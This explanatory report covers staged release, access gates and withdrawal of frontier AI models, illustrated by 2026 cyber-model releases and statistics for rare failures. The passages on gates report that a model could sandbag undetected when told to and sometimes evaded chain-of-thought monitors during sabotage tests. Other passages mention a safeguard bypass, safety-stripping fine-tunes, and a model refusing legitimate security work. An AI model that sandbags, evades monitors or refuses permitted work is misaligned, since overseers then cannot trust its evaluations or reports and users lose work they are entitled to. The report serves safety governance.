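# Designing staged rollout and shutdown procedures for frontier AI systems

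## How a frontier model is released and what can be undone

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The company that trains it, the developer, also decides who may use it. Developers usually widen access in steps, from their own staff to a small outside group and then to customers generally. A staged rollout is a plan to take those steps only as evidence of safety accumulates. A shutdown procedure is a plan for withdrawing a model from its users without causing more damage than necessary. How well either plan can work depends first on where the model is hosted and who has access to it.

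Training produces a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that hold what the model has learned. Servers load these numbers and compute with them to answer a question. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run or alter the model, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for tiers of openness, puts the weights at the centre of the dispute over open AI. With a hosted model, the developer or a cloud partner keeps the file on its own servers, and users send requests over a network. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), produced by a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, defines this as access in which the user never possesses the model. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download and run.

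### The path of a request

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks the firm's claims assistant to summarise a medical report. The insurer is a deployer, meaning it has built an application on a model that another company, the developer, trained. The application adds its own instructions to the clerk's question and sends both to a cloud provider where the insurer has an account. Some deployers also use a gateway, a service that passes requests to many models through one connection. The cloud provider checks the account and the model name, and the request goes on to the servers that hold the model's weights. Those servers and the programming interface (API) in front of them belong to either the developer or the cloud provider, depending on the route. Software around the model screens the request, the model computes an answer, and the answer returns to the clerk along the same path.

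Access can be cut off at each hand-over, and a cut closer to the weights affects more users. The insurer can close the clerk's account or switch the assistant off. A gateway can drop the model from its list. The cloud provider can block one customer or remove the model for all of them. The developer can revoke a customer's key, refuse a class of requests or take the model off its interface, and whoever runs the servers can stop them. Deleting every copy of the weights would make the model permanently unavailable.

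In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had been selling the model through Amazon Bedrock, its own service, and Claude Platform on AWS, which gives customers Anthropic's native platform (AWS, 2026). On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time (21:21 UTC), according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

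IsDown's copy of Anthropic's status entry, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), gives the time of the suspension notice as 00:50 UTC on 13 June, about three and a half hours after the order. At 01:26 UTC AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Netlify, a web-hosting company that runs a gateway, reported failing requests at 08:25 UTC, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). These are the times of the notices, and requests may have begun to fail earlier. The wording of the AWS message suggests that AWS controlled access for Bedrock customers and that Anthropic therefore could not complete its withdrawal without a reseller's help. Netlify had nothing to switch off because access had already ended upstream.

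Customers had reason to expect much longer notice, because AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* listed an end-of-life date of no sooner than 9 June 2027 and a legacy period of at least six months.

A developer can only cut off misuse that it can see, so it needs information from the services that distribute its model. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days, including on Amazon's service. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, reported that AWS advised customers to isolate Fable 5 in separate projects with a data-sharing setting and to keep their production work under zero retention. When Fable 5.1 followed in September, AWS (2026) told customers that Anthropic's additional policies on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever the company offers the model.

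### How far each form of release reverses

Access to a frontier model ranges from internal use to full publication. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) states that once the public can download the weights, the developer can neither rescind access nor monitor use. Before that point, the developer can end access, but this does not undo what the model has already produced, such as code that now runs in other systems or advice that someone has followed.

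During training, the model exists only inside the developer's systems. The company can stop the run, return to an earlier saved version or delete the file without affecting customers. This stage is the easiest to reverse, but it still carries risks. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, Meta judged that loss-of-control risks may be similarly likely in any type of deployment, including internal deployment. Its highest risk level includes models that could contribute to a catastrophe while still in development.

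Internal use begins when the developer's own staff start using the model. Some laws treat this phase differently from release. Management can end it by telling staff to stop, though this interrupts the company's own projects. With limited access, the developer lets selected outsiders use the model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic knew each recipient and could revoke their access individually.

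General availability opens the model to any customer who accepts the terms. The developer can still withdraw it within hours, as happened in June 2026, but doing so now affects people the developer has never met, who may have no substitute ready. The withdrawal can also be reversed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

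Publishing a model's weights is fundamentally different from hosting it, because the developer hands over the file. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do with a running service: monitor use, impose rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain the model for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and share the result without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers cannot roll back all existing copies at once or guarantee that users will adopt an improved version.

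OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that it is downloaded over three million times a month from Hugging Face, a large site for distributing model weights, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. If OpenAI took down the download page, the copies already on other machines would still run.

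According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the main control that remains after a model's weights are published lies with distribution platforms and downstream deployers, which can check who their customers are and monitor how they use the model. Developers can also watermark weights, and researchers can infer which base model a variant came from. These techniques help identify a copy but do not stop it from running. A developer that is unsure about publishing can release the weights in a more limited way, such as to approved researchers only, but a single leak would then have the same effect as publication. Theft of the weights also has this effect, even if the model is only hosted or still in training, because the developer can no longer withdraw it.

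The same property protects users, because a hospital that runs its own copy of a model cannot suddenly lose access to it, as Fable 5's customers did on a Friday evening. The MAIAM paper argues against open release at the frontier but credits open weights with allowing private local use and independent auditing, and with reducing dependence on a few providers. Withdrawing a hosted model may also keep a capability out of circulation only temporarily, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leading open models trail leading closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

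### Safeguards, jailbreaks and safety frameworks

A safeguard is a measure that blocks, detects or limits harmful use or behaviour of a model. Anthropic protected Fable 5 in layers by training it to decline dangerous requests, analysing past usage for patterns of misuse, and running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block it when it looks harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which makes repairing safeguards after release an ordinary part of running a model.

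Amazon researchers found the bypass that led to the June order by getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Because Fable 5 is a hosted model, the company could apply the new classifier to every user. A developer that publishes weights can release a similar classifier alongside them, but anyone who runs a copy can leave it out.

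A frontier safety framework is a document that describes how a developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the frameworks name capability thresholds, such as meaningful help with building a biological weapon, and tie each threshold to stronger security for the weights and stronger safeguards on use. Eleven of the twelve covered weight security, nine stated conditions for halting a deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

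Companies wrote these commitments themselves and can change them. In April 2026, Meta replaced "Stop" at its critical risk level with "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the level below with "Deploy with mitigations", so METR's count no longer describes every current version. Laws now determine some of what these commitments must contain. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both that statute and the EU's code of practice.

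### Harms that appear only in use

Tests before release miss some risks that appear only in use. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, and that developers then struggle to prevent misuse once a model is widely deployed. OpenAI treats the capabilities found in a one-time test as a lower bound on what may emerge in the real world. It expects to handle some risks, such as influence operations, mainly by monitoring after release.

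Part of the gap comes from the number of requests. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one request out of a million, and failures are independent. A test of *n* requests then catches at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*. That probability is about 1% for 10,000 requests, and testers would need roughly three million requests to reach 95%. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about a hundred such failures daily. These figures are invented, but the same pattern holds for any rare failure, and attackers trigger failures more often than chance would because they search for weaknesses.

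Fable 5 shows how soon after launch a safeguard bypass can emerge, though not what harm one can do. Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet three days after launch the government had acted on a bypass. Anthropic said the finding was minor because less capable models reproduced the same results.

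The central problem of staged rollout is that wider use reveals rare failures but also increases the number of people a failure can hurt and the number who lose something when the model is withdrawn. Shutting down a model with a hundred testers takes away a tool they were only trying out. In June, Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been on sale for three days, so that figure is more plausibly the number of people who could open it than the number who had come to rely on it. A year later, the same order would have disrupted far more finished products and work routines.

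Releasing a model to a small group first eases the conflict, because common failures appear while few people are affected. It helps less with misuse, because vetted partners seldom behave like criminals and evidence of hostile use tends to appear after wider release. If the model's weights are open, the developer can no longer withdraw it when that evidence appears.

### Who controls what

Six parties recur in decisions about release and withdrawal, and one company can fill several of these roles at once. Amazon was reselling Fable 5 when its own researchers found the bypass, and Anthropic both develops its models and deploys them in the Claude.ai chat service.

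| Party | What it controls | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, the weights before publication, safeguards, its own interface, the terms it sets for resellers | Recall published weights, or undo what users have done with answers |
| Cloud provider | Its servers, its customers' accounts, the models on its list | Keep a model on sale against the developer's will, or restore one that the developer has withdrawn |
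| Deployer | The choice of model, the instructions around it, its own users' access, any substitute it has prepared | Keep a hosted model running after the developer ends access |
| User | The requests, and the use of the answers | See or change the safeguards, or delay a withdrawal |
| Bystander (someone whom the model's use affects but who does not use it) | No point on the path; only complaint, publicity or a lawsuit | Stop a harmful use directly |
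| Regulator | Legal orders to the companies within its jurisdiction | Switch off a hosted model without a company's cooperation, or reach every copy of an open-weight one |

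## Stages: who gets access, and to what

As long as a developer hosts a model, the developer can decide how much of it each group of users can access. A stage is a period in which a defined group has access to defined abilities under defined safeguards. Each stage has four settings. The audience is the people who may use the model, from the developer's own staff to anyone with an account. The abilities are what the model can do, given its size, its training and the tools attached to it. The safeguards determine how much of that ability a user can reach. The volume or pace is how much people may use the model and how quickly access widens, which a developer can control with a cap on seats or a fixed wait before the next group joins.

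The number of users is a poor measure of how far a rollout has gone, because a developer can change other settings, such as safeguards, independently. Loosening the safeguards for ten existing users may carry more risk than admitting a thousand new users under the current ones.

### Canary releases, beta tests and price tiers

Software engineers often introduce an update with a canary release, in which they send a small random share of traffic to the new version and compare its errors with those of the old one. A random sample suits this purpose because it resembles the whole user base, but it also contains attackers in their usual proportion. Someone who opens 100 accounts has a 63% chance of getting at least one into a random 1% sample (1 − 0.99^100). In a staged rollout, the developer instead chooses the first users based on who they are.

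A beta test collects bug reports and complaints from volunteers who try an unfinished product, usually after the decision to launch. A price tier admits anyone who pays. A stage can also charge for use. Once their free credits run out, participants in Claude Mythos Preview pay Anthropic $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but nobody could get access just by paying.

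*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, recommends that developers try frontier models in limited, experimental settings before they consider full deployment, and adapt their plans to what they learn. It calls this an emerging and less-explored guardrail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as gradual release over a predetermined time, with intervals for monitoring and research. These intervals are useful only if developers can change the release plan in response to what they find.

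### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes four versions, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI published the smallest in February and the next two in May and August. It held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Synced (2019) dates the final release to 5 November and notes that OpenAI also withheld the code and training data at first.

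The public stages differed only in how capable the released model was. Anyone could download each version from its first day, without safeguards or limits on use. In a separate stage, OpenAI let four research institutions study the larger models early, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface.

OpenAI wanted the intervals between releases to give it time to analyse the risks of one model size before publishing the next, and to give the public time to become more sceptical of what it reads. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plan for the largest version.

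Researchers at Cornell, one of the partners, asked people to rate the credibility of generated text. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest, and took the small last increase as a reason to publish. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen texts) and showed that it could write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, although the company had said in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9%. That shortfall matters when machine text is rare. If a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine text, and one post in a hundred comes from a machine, about five in every six posts it flags were written by people.

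OpenAI also watched public forums, where it found people discussing spam and phishing but no code for either. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method would probably miss states and skilled criminal groups.

OpenAI published despite results on propaganda and detection that gave reasons for caution, so it is hard to say what finding would have stopped it. Its options had also narrowed, because by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November larger models were public. OpenAI said it completed the plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release. The nine-month rollout produced evidence about each model size before the next came out, but it was a weak test of whether a developer would stop.

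### Six releases from 2026

A host can use all four settings, and the cyber models of 2026 show several combinations. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use) and writing exploits (code that uses them). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, summarised Anthropic's reason as giving the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic relied mainly on the audience setting because it did not yet have the safeguards for general release. It planned to refine those safeguards on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk.

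Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced that about 150 more organisations were joining the project and repeated that the company had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general access to such capabilities. A week later, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and limited Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Fable 5's general release therefore depended almost entirely on the safeguards that the June bypass got around. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic extended Mythos 5's cyber capabilities to more defenders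 through security partners' products and a verification programme.

OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra by function. Its *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September but limited advanced cyber work to a group of testers. It plans to extend that access next to Daybreak Blue, a tier for vetted defenders. Safeguards also differ within the general audience, because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

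GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. The Indian Express reported that it went first to select customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised offensive testing, and that OpenAI opened the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to the whole tier the same day. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* lists GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards. Google chose a simpler rollout for Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, withholding the model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

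| Release | Audience | Abilities | Safeguards | Volume or pace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Full model, including cyber skills | Security requirements for new partners | Up to $100 million in free use; no general release planned | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Any customer | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | Strict; some legitimate security work turned away | General sale from the first day | Axios |
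| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | A few partners, then more defenders | Same underlying model as Fable 5 | Fewer than Fable 5 | Wider access from August | ThaiCERT |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | General users; testers for advanced cyber work | Strongest cyber functions withheld from general users | Refusal training; monitoring whenever the model uses tools | Testers first, then Daybreak Blue | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Specialised in finding and exploiting flaws | Monitoring; approved network addresses for high-risk tools | All approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks | Business Today |
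| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | A restricted group | Whole model withheld from the public | — | Public release deferred | Digital Journal |

(A dash marks a missing detail.)

### How a user becomes trusted

Anthropic picked the first Glasswing partners itself but now also takes applications. As of October 2026, its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers. Defense Access, the lowest, covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply for it with a government photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and allows up to 75 users. A testing firm must show evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each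 application for this tier together with the US government. It aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but has no target for Specialized Access.

Checks continue after approval. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse. Security firms need separate approval to use their access for clients, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a similar mix of identity verification, monitoring and legal attestations, with hardware security keys compulsory for individual accounts from September. Vendors such as CrowdStrike and Cisco can build the models into their products, but it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that their customers do not automatically get direct access.

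These procedures check applicants' identities and account security more reliably than their intentions. Even the simpler checks on identity and security can fail. The Verge Today reported in May that at least a few unauthorised parties had obtained access to Mythos. If that is right, limiting access to about 50 hand-picked organisations did not keep everyone else out.

Trusted users can get very different levels of access depending on their tier. OpenAI tested how often its models comply with advanced requests, such as those involving exploit chains or ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% of them. Daybreak Blue, the lower trusted tier, removes the screening systems around Sol, but the rate rose only to 2.0% because the model itself still refused. Defenders in that tier therefore had hardly more access for this kind of work than ordinary customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber,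 which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

### What the head start produced

Defenders gain from early access if they can find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed before attackers have an equally capable model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months. Researchers conventionally wait 90 days before publishing a new vulnerability, so the lead would last roughly two to four of those periods.

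The partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150.

Anthropic reported that in its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model rated 6,202 findings as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 deserved the rating. Of the estimated 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 75 (about 14%) had a patch. The share was low partly because many of the 90-day periods were still running, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could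 not write patches fast enough.

Meanwhile, companies had used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and did not depend on volunteers. A shortage of people to fix flaws may therefore limit defenders more than a lack of access to the best model. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations concluded that defenders are likely to be overwhelmed in the near term, as attackers use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

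OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber have the same weakness. The Indian Express relayed OpenAI's claims of 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, which Mozilla rated as high severity, and working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings with proposed patches, and Mozilla had begun to release fixes. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* says the owners had patched everything, which is hard to reconcile with Mozilla having only begun to release fixes. It also puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability, and an attacker with an equally capable model could expect to pay a similar amount.

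Most of these numbers come from companies that sell the models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. Mozilla's ratings and the outside reviews support the claim that the models find real flaws, but they do not show how many attacks early access prevented.

### When small steps need no stages

Most new models improve only a little on those already available, and a critic could argue that such models don't need a staged release. If a developer tests a model well, leaves a margin for error and monitors for misuse, a limited first release adds delay but little safety. The last stage of GPT-2's release fits this argument because larger models were already public.

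The case for skipping a stage is weak for the 2026 cyber models. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs using Mythos Preview, more than ten times the number it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the increase in capability was large in the area that mattered. Anthropic also said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. A developer of such a model therefore cannot rely on safeguards to make a stage unnecessary.

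A staged release can also make sense when the model's abilities have barely changed. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6-Cyber at the same capability level as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the specialised model did worse on one test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Restricting it was still reasonable because it carried out nearly all the requests that Sol refused. A canary release is enough for routine updates that add little ability and leave the safeguards as strong as before.

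### Who gets the head start

Early access favours large companies, and at first it favoured those in the United States. All eleven of Glasswing's outside launch partners have their headquarters there, and several sell cloud or security services to the firms that had to wait. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's Solaiman and colleagues had already written in 2019 that private sharing should not excessively harm researchers with limited computing resources and that developers should avoid conflicts of interest in commercial settings.

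Anthropic responds that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A patch from such a vendor protects customers who never use the model. The June group also covered more than 15 countries and added sectors such as water and healthcare. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the company later lifted its initial confidentiality terms, so outsiders could learn from the findings. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help open-source maintainers.

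This justifies starting with widely used software, but it doesn't answer the smaller defender's complaint. A hospital or a local security firm also has its own code that no vendor will scan. When about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. The Vanguard USA reports a complaint from security researchers that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's 2.0% figure makes that complaint plausible.

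A separate problem is that the seller decides who gets access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to make that decision for early access. Such a board could admit a wider range of users, and it would reassure auditors who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Under its current rules, Anthropic can withdraw access at its own discretion, and the US government has a part in admitting users to the top tier, which foreign applicants may not consider neutral.

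### Stages for an open-weight model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls who uses the model, which safeguards stay in place or how much the model is used. The developer can still choose which abilities to publish, as OpenAI did when it released the smallest GPT-2 model first. It can later add abilities but not withdraw them, and users can extend them through fine-tuning. The developer also still decides when to release its next model, but it cannot control how fast the current one spreads.

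All four settings are available before publication if the developer hosts the model first. Stability AI tried this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Sending the weights to a few approved researchers is riskier than hosting because every recipient can leak them. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with four recipients, 40% with 50 and 87% with 200. With hosted access, the developer can cancel a stolen password, so a larger early audience adds less risk.

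The hosted stage must also resemble the conditions after publication. A test with all the safeguards running reveals little about a model whose future users can remove them, so early testers need permission to fine-tune the model and switch the safeguards off. The Middlebury researchers tested GPT-2 in roughly this way by training it on extremist texts before OpenAI published the largest version.

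## Gates: the evidence for moving to the next stage

A gate is the condition a developer must meet before the next stage begins. It can be a date, a test result or an approval. Most releases combine these, and each can fail in a different way.

### Dates, test results and approvals

A date gate opens when a set time has passed. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Customers can plan around a date, and a fixed wait gives early users time to report problems. However, the time passes whether or not anyone has looked for problems, and a company that misses an announced date loses sales and credibility. A date works better as a minimum wait, after which the developer still needs evidence to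 move to the next stage.

A test gate depends on a measurement. For example, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards before the company releases a model with "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

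Test results can also be inconclusive. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it later rated the model Critical. A company that waited for proof of danger could have treated the same early results as a pass, so a gate's rule for inconclusive results needs to be set before testing begins. Tests can also measure the wrong thing, or the model may behave differently when tested. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose (sandbagging), the model could do so without being detected.

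An approval gate opens when a named person or body agrees. A reviewer can weigh evidence that no test covers, such as a customer's odd complaint. But the reviewer may lack time or expertise, report to the executive who wants to launch, or never reply.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a stage runs *n* independent tasks and nobody sees a harmful event. If the true rate of harmful events is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

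A stage that completes 100,000 tasks without a harmful event therefore leaves a rate of 3 in 100,000 possible. If the next stage handles 10 million tasks a day, that rate would produce 300 harmful events daily. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the clean record is not enough to establish that.

To bound the rate at one event a day, the developer needs 30 million tasks without an event. The full service would run that many in three days, but an early stage with 100,000 tasks a day would need 300 days. So when failures are rare, the developer can justify moving from a small stage to a large one only by waiting most of a year or adding another kind of evidence.

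One harmful event raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs nearly 60% more tasks to support the same claim. The developer should specify in each gate, in advance, whether one event means more testing or a halt. More testing is reasonable after a wrong date in a summary, but a single instance of working instructions for a biological weapon should stop the rollout.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI also gathered evidence by simulating more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's work with Codex, its coding tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents the simulation as a way to forecast such behaviour. It is good evidence about which model misbehaves more often, but for a kind of event that never appeared in the simulation, the upper bound on its rate would still be about 1 in 18,000,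 or some 550 events a day at 10 million tasks a day.

### Why real use breaks the assumptions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that tasks are independent, that later tasks resemble earlier ones, and that someone notices every harmful event. Deployment breaks all of these assumptions, usually in ways that make the bound on the rate of harmful events too low.

An attacker who fails to jailbreak a model tries another wording, and one who succeeds may publish the method, which thousands of people may then repeat within hours. Failures therefore come in clusters, so the average failure rate in a quiet month poorly predicts the next month's rate.

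Early users also differ from later ones. Suppose only 100 of the 100,000 clean tasks were attempts at misuse. For misuse, *n* is then 100, and the bound is 3%. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a day after general release, up to 300 a day could succeed. A first stage of vetted partners may contain no attacks, so its clean record would give no bound on misuse. The developer therefore has to pay people to attack the model during the stage and count their attempts separately.

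Some harms appear long after the task that caused them. If a model writes a security flaw into a customer's software in March, an attacker may not exploit it until autumn. A developer who decides on moving to the next stage before then will count the task as harmless. The developer can partly correct for this by counting only tasks old enough for the harm in question to have appeared, but this lengthens the stage.

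Monitors also miss some harmful events. If they catch a fraction *d* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*), so it doubles if they catch only half. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. In tests that pushed Astra to evade these monitors, it sometimes did so while carrying out sabotage tasks. Since *d* can fall from one model to the next, the developer must measure it again for each model.

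### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query it refuses in one test may still get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability of a dangerous answer the query's elicitation probability. A pass-or-fail test records the refusal but doesn't measure this probability.

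The method estimates the elicitation probability for every test query and uses the highest ones, because those queries usually account for most of the risk. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *Q*(*n*) by roughly the same factor. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

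In an invented example, the worst query in 100 produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 tries. If *Q* is the probability of a dangerous answer, −log *Q* (using natural logarithms) has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further tenfold increase in queries also cuts it by a quarter, it falls to 3.9 at 100,000 queries, so the worst query in 100,000 would produce a dangerous answer about once in 50 tries. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found no dangerous answers.

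Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on queries about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the single worst query, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low matter most for a gate because they can let a dangerous model through.

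A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since it separates 30 events a day from 300. The experiments also used short proxies for harm, such as the probability of a key word in a dangerous recipe. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and they did not study attackers who adapt. The largest jump they tested was about a thousandfold. Going from a sample of 100,000 tasks to one day of 10 million is a hundredfold jump, but going to a month at that pace is a 3,000-fold jump. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast while the model is in use, which would suit a rollout in many small steps.

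### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim such as "opening this model to all paying customers will cause no more than one serious event a day". It then breaks that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The smaller claims might be that ordinary users rarely trigger harm, based on the clean record from the last stage; that attackers rarely get past the safeguards, based on the findings of hired testers; that monitors catch most of what remains; and that staff can cut access within an hour.

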